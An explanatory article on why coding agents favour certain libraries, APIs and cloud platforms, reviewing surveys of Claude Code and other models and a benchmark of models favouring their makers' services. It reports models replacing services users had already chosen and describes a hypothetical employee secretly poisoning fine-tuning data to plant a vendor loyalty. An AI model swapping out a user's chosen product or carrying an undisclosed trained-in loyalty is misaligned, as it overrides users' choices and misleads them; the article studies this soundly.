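# Why coding agents favour certain libraries, APIs and cloud platforms, and how to tell accident from design

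## How a coding agent comes to choose a product

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history), runs commands, and creates and edits files. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known examples. Earlier AI assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent can take on a whole task and return working code. Most requests leave something unspecified, very often which software to use. Agents tend to choose the same few products, sometimes including one from the agent's own maker.

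The habit matters because agents now produce so much code. More than 40% of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's totals generally include private projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 new public projects and found traces of agents in 71.8% of them. In 41.2% of the projects, agents contributed to more than a fifth of the commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. The sample excludes projects with fewer than ten stars or 100 commits. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) used a cruder count and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. That figure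 is a minimum, because much agent work is unmarked. Amplifying is a research firm that markets its findings to software companies as competitive intelligence.

### From "add a database" to a commit

Suppose a programmer has just created an empty web project with Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and types "add a database" to an agent. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 requests like this, none of which named a product. In their sample exchange for a Next.js project, the agent recommends PostgreSQL and Drizzle and immediately starts installing.

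Before the model receives those three words, the software around it assembles a much longer prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the parts of Codex's prompt: instructions OpenAI wrote for the specific model, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current directory. The request goes in last. Nobody has chosen a product yet, unless one of those texts names one.

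The model replies by requesting a command, perhaps one that lists the project's files. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One of the files, package.json, shows that the project uses Next.js and TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. This nearly rules out tools built for Python. Ong and Vikati found that the existing project influenced the agent's choice more than the wording of the request did, so the earlier decision to use Next.js had already partly determined which database the agent would choose.

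The agent makes most of its choices in the next few steps, picking four products although the request named none. "Database" could mean PostgreSQL, SQLite, MongoDB or many others, and the agent settles on PostgreSQL. The website's code needs a way to query it, so the agent adds Drizzle, which lets programmers write database queries in TypeScript, rather than its rival Prisma. The database also has to run somewhere, either on the programmer's own machine for now or with a hosting company such as Supabase. Finally, the agent needs a package manager to download Drizzle, and JavaScript has at least four in common use.

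The agent then writes a description of the tables, a file that opens the connection and a setting for the database's address, and runs the build to check that they work. A failure can lead it to change an earlier choice. If Drizzle will not install, for example, the agent may fix the problem or switch to Prisma. If it switches, the finished code will show no sign that it tried Drizzle first.

The next step is to commit the code. Claude Code does this if the user asks, according to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*. *Agentic Much?*, an earlier survey by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), describes some agents that commit on their own or open a pull request.

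A programmer could step in at any of these points, but may not do so often. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, where older settings would have had the agent stop and ask. Because the classifier screens for danger, it can let through a safe package from a vendor the programmer would never have picked. Agents do sometimes ask anyway. In 136 of Ong and Vikati's 2,430 responses, a little under 6%, Claude Code asked the user a clarifying question and made no identifiable pick. In others it wrote the feature from scratch instead of installing any vendor's product.

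### What the agent has committed the project to

Drizzle is a library, which is code written by someone else that a project installs and uses. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands through which one program uses another. In commerce, the term usually refers to a service on a company's own computers that the project contacts over the internet, for example to charge a card or send an email. The company often supplies a development kit, a bundle of libraries and tools that saves programmers from writing API calls by hand. A cloud platform rents out the computers on which the finished project runs, and generally sells storage, databases and login systems too. "Vendor" means the company or project behind any of these, including the volunteers behind a free library.

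Replacing one of these products on the first day takes minutes. A year later, someone may have to rewrite and retest queries written in Drizzle's style across hundreds of files. Moving off a hosted database means copying live data without losing the orders that come in during the move. Leaving a login service can mean asking every user to set a new password, and the project pays for both services until the move is over. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse the edits, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. An early choice that nobody examined therefore has a good chance of staying, and the vendor gains a customer without having to persuade anyone.

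### Where a preference can sit

When an agent reaches for Drizzle, the inclination has to come from somewhere, and there are only three places to look.

One influence on the choice is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while the agent works. When the prompt is almost blank, the model's pick comes from its weights.

Another is the agent software, which engineers often call the harness. It comprises everything around the model, including the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions), the tools, the search function, the connectors to outside services, and the sandbox that limits what the agent can touch. A single sentence in the system prompt could make the agent choose one company's database whenever the user doesn't specify one. Even without that instruction, if the agent has a connector for creating databases at one vendor and nothing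 comparable for its competitors, that vendor is the easiest to use. Users may not know what the software adds. Anthropic tells them that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the rule may have come from text that Claude Code inserted into the conversation.

The remaining place is the text the agent reads during the task, which includes the project's files, error messages, documentation and web pages. Many projects also keep a guidance file, commonly AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the software loads at the start of each session. The agent's maker controls little of this text. The project's owners write some of it, and vendors write their own documentation. Settings decide how much of it reaches the model. In Bolin's sample configuration for Codex, for instance, the web search tool has external access switched off. The less fresh text an agent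 can get, the more its choice depends on the model's weights.

A preference can also move from a model's weights into a project's files. Robbes and colleagues explain that agents sometimes write guidance files themselves, which the software later feeds back in. A model whose weights favour Drizzle might install it on Monday and note in the guidance file that the project uses it. On Tuesday, a different model with no such preference reads the note and writes more Drizzle code. Someone who inspected only Tuesday's session would correctly attribute the choice to the project's instructions, but would miss that the instructions came from the first model's preference.

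### How training sets the weights

Makers train a model in stages, and each stage can leave a preference behind.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text, including public code, tutorials and forum answers, gives the model its knowledge of programming and of what programmers usually do. If 60% of the tutorials connecting Next.js to a database use the same library, a well-trained model will give that library a probability of about 60% at the corresponding point, and an agent that always takes the most likely continuation will choose it 100% of the time. A library with even a modest lead in the data can therefore be chosen almost every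 time. The text also stops at some date, so the weights from this stage contain nothing about libraries released later.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Its maker corrects this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses written by people or other models. The collection may be meant to teach clear explanations or tidy code, but the sample answers still have to use specific products. If most of the sample web projects use the same hosting company, the model can learn to favour that company as well as to write tidy code.

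In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a score determines which of them to strengthen. For some kinds of task, the score comes from people's judgements of which answer is better. For coding, makers build reinforcement learning environments, each with a task, a workspace, tools and a grader. The grader, which can be a set of tests, fixed rules or another model, scores each attempt. After many attempts at the same task, the algorithm makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely, including the use of whichever products the model happened to choose.

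### Accident, policy and plant

Vendor bias means picking a vendor's product more often than a stated baseline would predict. The definition needs a baseline because a product can also be chosen often on merit. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that a tool Claude Code recommends nine times in ten may be better than its rivals or may just appear more often in the training data, and that their study cannot show which.

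A bias can have different origins. Incidental bias arises from training or design choices that people made for other reasons. A declared default is a preference the maker sets openly, in documentation, in a visible prompt or through an announced partnership. A planted loyalty is a preference for some party that someone deliberately trained into the model and did not disclose.

An invented company makes the difficulty plain. Marlstone sells hosted databases, and three agents from three different makers each receive the request "add a database" in identical empty projects. All of them produce this:

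```
npm install marlstone
import { connect } from "marlstone"
```

The first maker has never considered Marlstone. The company once had a generous free plan that attracted many tutorial writers, and their tutorials ended up in the pretraining data. The second maker has announced a partnership with Marlstone and, in its published system prompt, tells the agent to use Marlstone when the user names no database. At the third, an employee with a stake in Marlstone secretly added several thousand examples to the fine-tuning data, each showing an assistant choosing Marlstone for a new project.

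The repositories are identical, so reading the code won't tell these cases apart. The partnership is the easiest to identify because anyone can read the announcement, and if the preference comes only from the prompt, it should disappear when the sentence that created it is removed. The free plan and the employee are much harder to separate because both changed the model's weights in the same way, through training text that mentioned Marlstone more often than it otherwise would have. They differ in who put the text there and why, which has to be learned from people and records.

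Some cases fall between the definitions. A secret line in the system prompt is deliberate and undisclosed, but nobody trained the bias into the model, and deleting the line removes it. A maker might also test its agent before release, find that it accidentally favours a product the maker owns, and release it anyway. This case is harder to classify because the bias began as an accident, but the maker chose to keep it after the test.

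## Recording what an agent picks when no product is named

In the Marlstone example, all three agents clearly favoured Marlstone and only the reason was in doubt. In a real case, an investigator first has to find out how often an agent picks a product, because seeing it install Drizzle once tells them very little. The usual method is to send the agent many requests that name no product and record its primary pick each time, meaning the one product it installs or recommends first. Ong and Vikati's February 2026 survey of Claude Code is a good guide to this method, partly because they are frank about its weak points.

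### Wording the request

Ong and Vikati wrote five phrasings for each of 20 categories, such as payments, email and testing. A prompt that names no product can still narrow the choice through its other wording. In an earlier and much larger study, *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models for Python code that "uses open-source services" to do some job. They then counted commercial services, such as Google's paid speech recognition, alongside free libraries. The phrase may have steered some models away from commercial vendors, but the results can't show by how much.

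Wording also determines whether a survey records advice or action. "Add user authentication" should produce code. "I need a database, what should I use" may produce only an opinion, and a model's opinions turn out to be a poor guide to its code. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to rank the best Python libraries for five kinds of project, then had each model write the opening code for each project 100 times. They compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every pair of libraries, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. (Twist and colleagues used a version that also corrects for ties.)

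Only nine of the 40 combinations of model and project showed a statistically significant correlation, and those nine ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. Some of the failures are an artefact, because every model used SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, in practically all of its database projects, which left almost no ranking to compare. The mismatch is harder to explain away for programming languages, where the language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Code is therefore better evidence of what agents install than their recommendations are. Ong and Vikati mixed both kinds of request and counted either a recommendation or an installation as a pick, which makes their percentages a little harder to interpret.

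Phrasing the request several ways in each category shows how much the wording affects the agent's pick. In Ong and Vikati's data, the top pick stayed the same in 76% of phrasings on average. It stayed the same in all five phrasings for payments, deployment and databases, but in at most two for caching and file storage.

The language of the request also affects what an agent picks. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 requests to three agents in both English and Chinese. Translation changed the top pick in 30% of matched pairs for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, 47% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 61% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Repeating a request without translating it also changed the top pick, in about 21%, 30% and 35% of cases respectively. The effect of translation on vendors was still large. Companies that mainly serve mainland China received 0.7% of Claude's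 picks in English and 19.8% in Chinese, so an English-only survey would have suggested that Claude hardly ever chooses them.

### Starting from a clean project

Ong and Vikati built four new projects for the agent to work in: a project-management site in Next.js, a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. Not every category suits every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Three Claude models each answered every combination three times, making 2,430 responses.

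Even a nearly empty project determines some of the agent's picks. The Python project already used FastAPI, a framework for building web services, and Claude Code picked FastAPI for the API layer 100% of the time. Ong and Vikati call such picks tautological. In a less obvious case from their sample responses, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for testing and releasing code automatically, because the user was "already on GitHub". Researchers can drop the categories that their template decides. They can also use several templates and report the results for each separately.

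Results must be reported separately for each programming language when the projects use different ones. Among object-relational mappers (ORMs), Ong and Vikati found that SQLModel led across all projects with 35%, followed by Drizzle with 33%. But the two libraries don't compete, because SQLModel works only in Python and Drizzle only in JavaScript and TypeScript. Within its own language, each was well ahead, SQLModel with 72% and Drizzle with 61%. The table of changes in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the July 2026 rerun of the survey on the newer model Claude Fable 5, is therefore misleading when it shows Drizzle taking the ORM category from SQLModel.

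The project must also be clean before each request, or the answer to one can influence the next. If an agent adds PostgreSQL in request 12, it will probably build on PostgreSQL in request 13. Ong and Vikati reset their projects with two commands:

```
git checkout . && git clean -fd
```

The first restores edited files and the second deletes new ones. Neither undoes changes that the agent has committed or staged for a commit. They also leave in place anything the agent has stored outside the project and any files on the project's ignore list, which typically covers downloaded packages and local settings. Nobody has shown that such leftovers distorted the February results, but Amplifying had to collect the Python project's runs again for the July rerun because of contamination. Ong and Vikati took more care in their English and Chinese comparison. They gave every request a new session, isolated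 the agent's profile, wiped session data between requests and removed names that the agent might have recognised as signs of a benchmark.

### Repeating the run

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Twist and colleagues ran each model at its default settings and saw more varied libraries from models with a default temperature of 1.0 than from those with a default of 0.6 or 0.7. A difference between two models' library choices may therefore come from a setting that anyone can change.

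When Ong and Vikati gave the same model the same request in the same project three times, all three picks matched in 73% of cases. In another 25%, two of the three matched. Full agreement ranged from 93% for package managers to 40% for real-time features such as live chat.

Three runs can show that an agent's pick is unstable, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes that pick. An agent that chooses Drizzle six times in ten will still choose it in all three runs about a fifth of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). Zhang and colleagues ran each open request 20 times, which is quick when a model only has to return one piece of code. Agents are slower. Ong and Vikati's 2,430 responses took 88 seconds each on average, or about 59 hours of agent time in total. With 20 runs each instead of three, the total would have been more than two weeks.

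### Deciding what counts as the pick

A person or a program must then read thousands of responses and extract one product from each. Simple rules work well for short pieces of code. Zhang and colleagues searched for the library names and web addresses that identify each service, and asked GPT-4o about any code that matched nothing. Two of the team then spent about 70 hours each checking 10,000 labels by hand and reported no mistakes.

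An agent may compare five products, install two and mention another for later, so its main pick can be unclear. Ong and Vikati had separate Claude Code sessions read the responses and name the main pick, so Claude labelled its own output. If Claude tends to choose Vercel for deploying websites, it might also label an ambiguous response as choosing Vercel. A hand check of 50 labels found about 85% of them correct. In the PostgreSQL and Drizzle exchange, the labeller made an error by recording Drizzle, in the ORM category, when the user had asked for a database.

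Ong and Vikati made this step stricter for the English and Chinese comparison. Under the written rules, for instance, a pick is what the response recommends, even if it names another product first, and a library that only connects to a service doesn't count. Two coders then independently labelled the same 60 responses, without seeing the existing labels, and agreed on 59.

In February, 357 of the 2,430 responses contained no pick. Besides the clarifying questions already mentioned, 68 stopped to request permission and 61 were empty or nearly so. Ong and Vikati left all 357 out of their percentages, so a reader needs to know whether a figure covers all responses or only those with an identifiable pick. For payments, Claude Code chose Stripe in 64 of the 70 responses with an identifiable pick, or 91%, but it gave 90 responses in that category, so only 71% of them ended in a clear choice of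 Stripe.

### How far to trust the percentage

Ong and Vikati attached Wilson score intervals to their percentages, a standard method that works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For Stripe, picked 64 times out of 70, the 95% interval runs from 82.5% to 96%. When one product takes all n picks, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), so 21 picks out of 21 are compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

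The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, because the calculation ignores labelling mistakes, as Ong and Vikati point out, and treats the 70 picks as independent. The picks come from five phrasings in two projects, put repeatedly to three closely related models. Running the same requests another hundred times would narrow the interval but would not show what Claude Code does in a third project.

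### Measuring concentration

The recorded picks can show how unevenly models' choices fall across vendors. Zhang and colleagues could examine this on a large scale, with 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, from speech recognition to cloud hosting. For each scenario, they had identified at least five services from different providers. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V2.5. All are now old, and the researchers used them as plain chat models, with no repository to read or commands to run.

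They measured concentration with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\,c_k}{nT}$$

Here n is the number of vendors, T is the total number of picks and c_k is how often the model picked vendor k, with the vendors sorted from least to most picked. Suppose a model makes 100 picks among four vendors, with sorted counts of 2, 3, 5 and 90. The formula multiplies these counts by −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −6 − 3 + 5 + 270 = 266. The denominator is 4 × 100 = 400, which gives an index of 0.665, compared with 0 for an even split.

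With four vendors, the index can't exceed 300/400, or 0.75, which it would reach if one vendor received all 100 picks. In general, the maximum for n vendors is (n − 1)/n. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum as 1, but the formula only approaches 1 as the number of vendors grows.

Gini indexes are hard to compare across categories because the maximum possible score depends on the number of vendors. A complete monopoly in a two-vendor category scores only 0.50. A ten-vendor category in which four vendors receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 picks and the other six receive none scores 0.70. Ranking by Gini index would therefore rate the second category as more concentrated than the monopoly, even though four vendors compete in it.

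In Zhang and colleagues' method, a model's score also depends on the other models' picks, because n includes every provider that any of the seven models used in that scenario. If the other six models had between them used six more vendors, the model with counts of 90, 5, 3 and 2 would have scored 0.866 instead of 0.665 with the same picks. Dividing by the maximum possible score only partly corrects this, since the adjusted score still rises from 0.89 to 0.96.

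The median index across models and scenarios was 0.80. Model averages ranged from 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, averaging 0.91, and login systems were the least, at 0.66. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much of that gap comes from the number of vendors. The plain shares are easier to read. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition code, whereas no provider exceeded 50% for login systems.

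Comparing models within one scenario is fairer, because they share the same n. For marketing email, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.55. But GPT-4o scored high mostly because 80% of its code used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, which belongs to no company. Ong and Vikati would have classed that code as "custom", so the high score reflects a tendency to use no email vendor rather than a strong preference for one.

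A high Gini index doesn't establish vendor bias either, since it doesn't compare the picks with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues also compared picks with market shares, which is a separate step.

### Reaching for the familiar library

Twist and colleagues came closer to a baseline by using tasks with known solutions. They took 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, after removing any task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks did not use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but the models used it in responses to 192 of those 305.

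The prompt told the models to use some external library, which could have inflated the number, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other wordings, some less strict. NumPy may also have been a sensible choice in some of the 192 cases, since a reference solution without it shows only that one programmer managed without it. Still, comparing the models' code with reference solutions is a better test than measuring concentration alone, because it shows models adding a popular library to tasks that don't require it.

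The open-ended projects gave starker results. All eight models used SQLAlchemy in 99% or 100% of their database projects. For web servers, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018. FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) much faster, though Twist and colleagues acknowledge that stars are a weak measure of merit. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared.

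### Replacing a product the user had chosen

In the cases so far, the user has expressed no preference. Zhang and colleagues became interested in the subject after a model overrode a user's choice. One of them was debugging a voice-control program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition framework, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for help. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a pay-per-use service that the request had not mentioned.

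To see how common this was, they gave the seven models code that already used a particular service and assigned one of five tasks: fix a bug, translate the code into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove dead code. In 11,582 of 571,057 responses (2.0%), the model replaced the service with another provider's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Debugging and translation led to the most replacements, while adding tests or features led to them in only 0.3% of responses. This makes sense because a model can add a test without rewriting the existing code.

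Models replaced Vercel's services in 16% of cases but never replaced MongoDB or Twilio, each of which appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

The evidence that the models were substituting providers they favour is mixed. Google was the most common replacement, at 14.9%, but the rest were spread across many providers, and the overall distribution did not correlate significantly with the models' choices for open requests. Replacement was most frequent in data visualisation, at 12.1%, where models sometimes swapped a paid service for a simple Python library. Many replacements may be a side effect of the models rewriting more code than necessary.

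Zhang and colleagues showed altered code to 50 people with at least two years' experience in computing, and 87% of their votes judged it an acceptable response to the prompt. The researchers report this as 87% of participants failing to notice the change, but they had asked whether the response was acceptable, so some people may have noticed the new service and not minded. When the researchers pointed out the change in the Dragonfly example, 66% called it unnecessary and 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose.

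### Asking the model to stop

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven instructions that a user might add to a prompt. They used a smaller set of prompts and deliberately included many that had triggered replacements before, so the starting rate in the table is about 30% rather than 2%. The figures are averages across the seven models.

| Added instruction | Gini index for open requests | Responses replacing the user's service |
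|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 29.9% |
| Reason step by step | 0.87 | 26.8% |
| Avoid bias (wording from earlier research) | 0.87 | 41.3% |
| Answer quickly | 0.87 | 43.7% |
| Be fair and objective | 0.87 | 43.6% |
| Write several versions using different services | 0.76 | not tested |
| Do not change the service | not tested | 19.9% |
| Use this particular service | not tested | 10.0% |

Telling the models to be fair and objective backfired. All seven replaced more services, by an average of nearly 14 percentage points. Perhaps the instruction led them to reconsider a choice the user had already made. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because telling them to answer quickly, with no mention of fairness, had the same effect.

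Naming the service to keep worked best, cutting the replacement rate by about 20 points. Some of that fall could be luck, because the researchers had picked many of these prompts for having caused replacements earlier. Luck would not explain why naming the service did 10 points better than a general request to leave it alone. For users with no service in mind, the only instruction that reduced concentration was to write several versions, which leaves them five programs to read and choose between.

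### What Claude Code picked in 2026

In the more recent Claude Code surveys, agents worked in real project folders. The table gives some of the main results from February, for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 combined, and from the July rerun on Fable 5. "Custom" means the agent wrote the feature itself.

| Category | February 2026 | July 2026 (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 picks (94%) | GitHub Actions, 55 of 55 |
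| Payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 (91%) | Stripe, 21 of 21 |
| Deployment, Next.js site | Vercel, 100% | Vercel, 15 of 15 |
| Deployment, browser app | Vercel, 100% | Vercel, 47% |
| Deployment, Python service | Railway, 82% | Docker, 43% |
| Caching | Redis, 32 of 77 (42%) | Custom, 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Feature flags | Custom, 55 of 80 (69%) | Custom, 32 of 45 (71%) |

In February, Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript deployment. The traditional cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, received no primary picks for deployment in any language. Claude Code clearly could recommend Amazon products, since Amazon's S3 led the file-storage category with 33%. Products without primary picks could still come up in its answers. Claude Code never chose Netlify, a rival of Vercel, as its primary pick for deployment, but recommended it as the alternative 67 times.

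The samples are too small to support Amplifying's description of Stripe as having pulled further ahead by July. The intervals for February (64 out of 70) and July (21 out of 21) overlap, and all six of the picks Stripe missed in February were mock payment screens that the agent built for an app without a server. Vercel's fall from 100% to 47% in the browser app is much harder to attribute to chance, so a product that Claude Code always picked can evidently lose that position between model generations. Among Python database libraries, SQLModel led in February, but in July Fable 5 chose the older SQLAlchemy 73% of the time.

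The largest change was in how often the agent used no vendor at all. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's 761 identifiable picks, against 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share roughly doubled from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, whether Sonnet's figure is taken as 11% or as the 9.5% in the earlier report. Ong and Vikati got the lower figure in February by dividing the same 77 or so answers by all 810 of the model's responses, including those without a pick.

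Caching, which means keeping frequently used data close at hand, is an example of the change. When asked to "add caching" in the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 planned to use Redis, a widely used data store. Fable 5 wrote a small in-memory cache, explained that this was enough for a program running as a single process, and noted that Redis could replace it later. All 16 of Fable 5's handwritten caches named Redis as a possible replacement, and 53 of its 163 custom builds named some vendor as a future upgrade. A survey that records only the primary pick will count these as no preference, even though the agent told the next programmer which product to install.

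These results are for Claude Code and may not hold for other coding agents. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found that Codex and Claude Code had the same top pick in only seven of twelve categories. The results also go out of date quickly. By 6 October 2026, Amplifying had not listed a rerun of the full Claude Code survey on any model newer than Fable 5. Its autumn studies looked at what two other agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, use to build a whole app.

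New projects are also unusual. Twist and Zhang's *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of pull requests written by agents added a new library. Those that did made 2,128 additions, covering 1,119 different libraries, which Twist and Zhang take as a sign that agents don't rely on a small set of favourites. This can be consistent with the surveys, because the additions span several programming languages and many purposes, and an agent could use a thousand libraries overall while still installing Stripe every time someone asks for payments. The 1.3% figure is more useful here. In most of the work agents do, someone has already chosen the products, and in a growing number of projects an earlier agent made that choice.

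## Testing whether a model favours its own maker's services

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models programming tasks that the services of several large companies could handle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google services in 47% of the code it wrote directly, without agent tools. DeepSeek V3.2, whose Chinese developer has no known tie to Google, used them in 32% of its code for the same tasks, so much of Gemini's 47% probably has nothing to do with who made it. Any estimate of how much Gemini favours Google's services depends on the baseline chosen.

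### Four possible baselines

An equal split is the easiest baseline to calculate. The benchmark covers five large companies or alliances, so each would get 20%, which puts Gemini 2.5 Flash 27 percentage points above the baseline and DeepSeek 12 points above it. This baseline assumes that nobody has a good reason to prefer one company's products over another's. The Gini index, which measures concentration, depends on the same assumption and is useless for detecting favouritism. Across the ten models that Catal and colleagues tested for favouritism, the correlation between concentration and bias towards the maker was −0.015 in directly written code.

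Zhang and colleagues used market share, which at least allows for some products being better or better known than others. But it is a fair baseline only if past purchases are a good guide to what a new project needs. That is doubtful for a small website, since a cloud company's share may come mostly from banks and retailers that signed up years ago and would find it expensive to leave. Agents' picks also affect market share, so if agents keep installing one product, its share will rise until their preference looks normal.

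A panel of experienced engineers could choose a service for each task without knowing what any model had picked. Comparing the agent's choices with theirs comes closest to testing whether the agent chose well, which is what users care about. This method assumes that the engineers agree with one another and have no favourites, though many have spent their careers on one company's cloud. Hiring a panel is also expensive. The reference solutions that Twist and colleagues used are a less expensive version, with one programmer's choice for each task.

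Catal and colleagues used control models, which have no known tie to any of the vendors under comparison. A product's popularity, age and documentation should influence every model to some extent, so subtracting the controls' pick rate from the tested model's should remove most of those influences. The method assumes that the controls resemble the other models in everything relevant except the tie. It also can't detect a preference that all models share. If every model overuses Amazon's storage service equally, the measured bias is zero.

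### The tasks and the models

The VIBench benchmark has 20 scenarios in Python, including speech recognition, user login, file storage and log search. For each, the researchers checked official documentation to confirm that several companies offer a comparable service. A programmer who needs to pass messages between programs, for example, could use Amazon SNS and SQS, Google Cloud Pub/Sub, Microsoft's Azure Service Bus, or services from Alibaba and IBM.

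Each scenario has four tasks, which in the messaging scenario are publishing an event, reading a message, handling failed messages and sending a batch. When the model writes code directly, each task comes in three formats: a plain description, a partly written file with gaps to fill, and a description followed by a list of suitable services, which the model is free to ignore. The prompts call for an outside service, so models can't write the feature themselves, as Claude Code did in about a fifth of Fable 5's picks. VIBench therefore measures which vendor a model uses when it has to use one.

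Ten of the models are affiliated, meaning their maker owns one of the competing sets of services or has close ties to its owner. They come from Google, Amazon, OpenAI, IBM and Alibaba. The three controls are DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok-4.1 Fast. The researchers chose them from China, Europe and the United States so that the baseline would not depend on one region.

All 13 models answered each task five times in each format, producing 15,600 pieces of code. Ten of them, seven affiliated and three controls, also worked as agents in OpenCode, an open-source program that can run models from many makers. Each agent had to build a project of ten files. Four files matched the four tasks from the direct test, two were helper files and four did unrelated jobs such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content. The ten agents each worked through 20 scenarios in two prompt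 formats, five times each, for a total of 2,000 runs.

Keyword rules identified the vendors in the code, for instance by treating an import of `boto3` as a sign of Amazon. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand and agreed on 93.25% of them. After they settled the disagreements and corrected the rules, the rules matched 99.5% of the final labels. The second figure overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers had corrected them using the same 400 outputs.

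### Calculating the bias

If an output uses services from k companies, each company receives 1/k of a pick, with no attempt to identify a primary pick. For example, a file that imports both Google and Amazon libraries counts as half a pick for each.

The bias in a scenario is the affiliated model's pick rate for its own maker's services minus the average rate at which the three controls pick those same services:

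$$\delta_{m,s} = p_{m,s} - p_{\text{ctrl},s}$$

Here m is the model and s is the scenario. The model's overall score is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each scenario:

$$\text{VIB}_m = \sum_s w_{m,s}\,\delta_{m,s}, \qquad w_{m,s} = \frac{n_{m,s}}{\sum_r n_{m,r}}$$

VIB stands for vertical integration bias, after the economists' term for a company that controls several stages of production.

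Suppose a Google model writes ten pieces of messaging code. Five use only Google, two use both Google and Amazon, and three use only Amazon. Each piece that uses both counts as half a pick for Google, so Google gets 5 + 2 × ½ = 6 picks out of 10, or 60%. If the controls use Google 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, the baseline is 30% and the model's bias is +30 pp. If the model uses Google for file storage 10% of the time, against a baseline of 20%, its bias there is −10 pp. With the same number of outputs in each scenario, the overall score is +10 pp.

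### More bias in agent runs

The table shows how often each affiliated model used services from its own maker or its maker's close partner, and how much higher or lower that rate was than the controls'.

| Model | Affiliation | Share, direct | Bias, direct | Share, agent | Bias, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | +18.8 pp | 71.4% | +39.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | −4.5 pp | 48.5% | +16.3 pp |
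| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | +12.2 pp | 53.1% | +30.8 pp |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | −13.8 pp | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | 35.1% | +7.9 pp | 38.1% | +18.2 pp |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | 27.7% | +0.5 pp | 26.8% | +6.9 pp |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | 3.3% | +3.1 pp | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.2% | 0.0 pp | 4.4% | +3.3 pp |
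| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | 3.2% | +2.9 pp | 4.0% | +2.4 pp |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | 2.8% | +2.6 pp | not tested | not tested |

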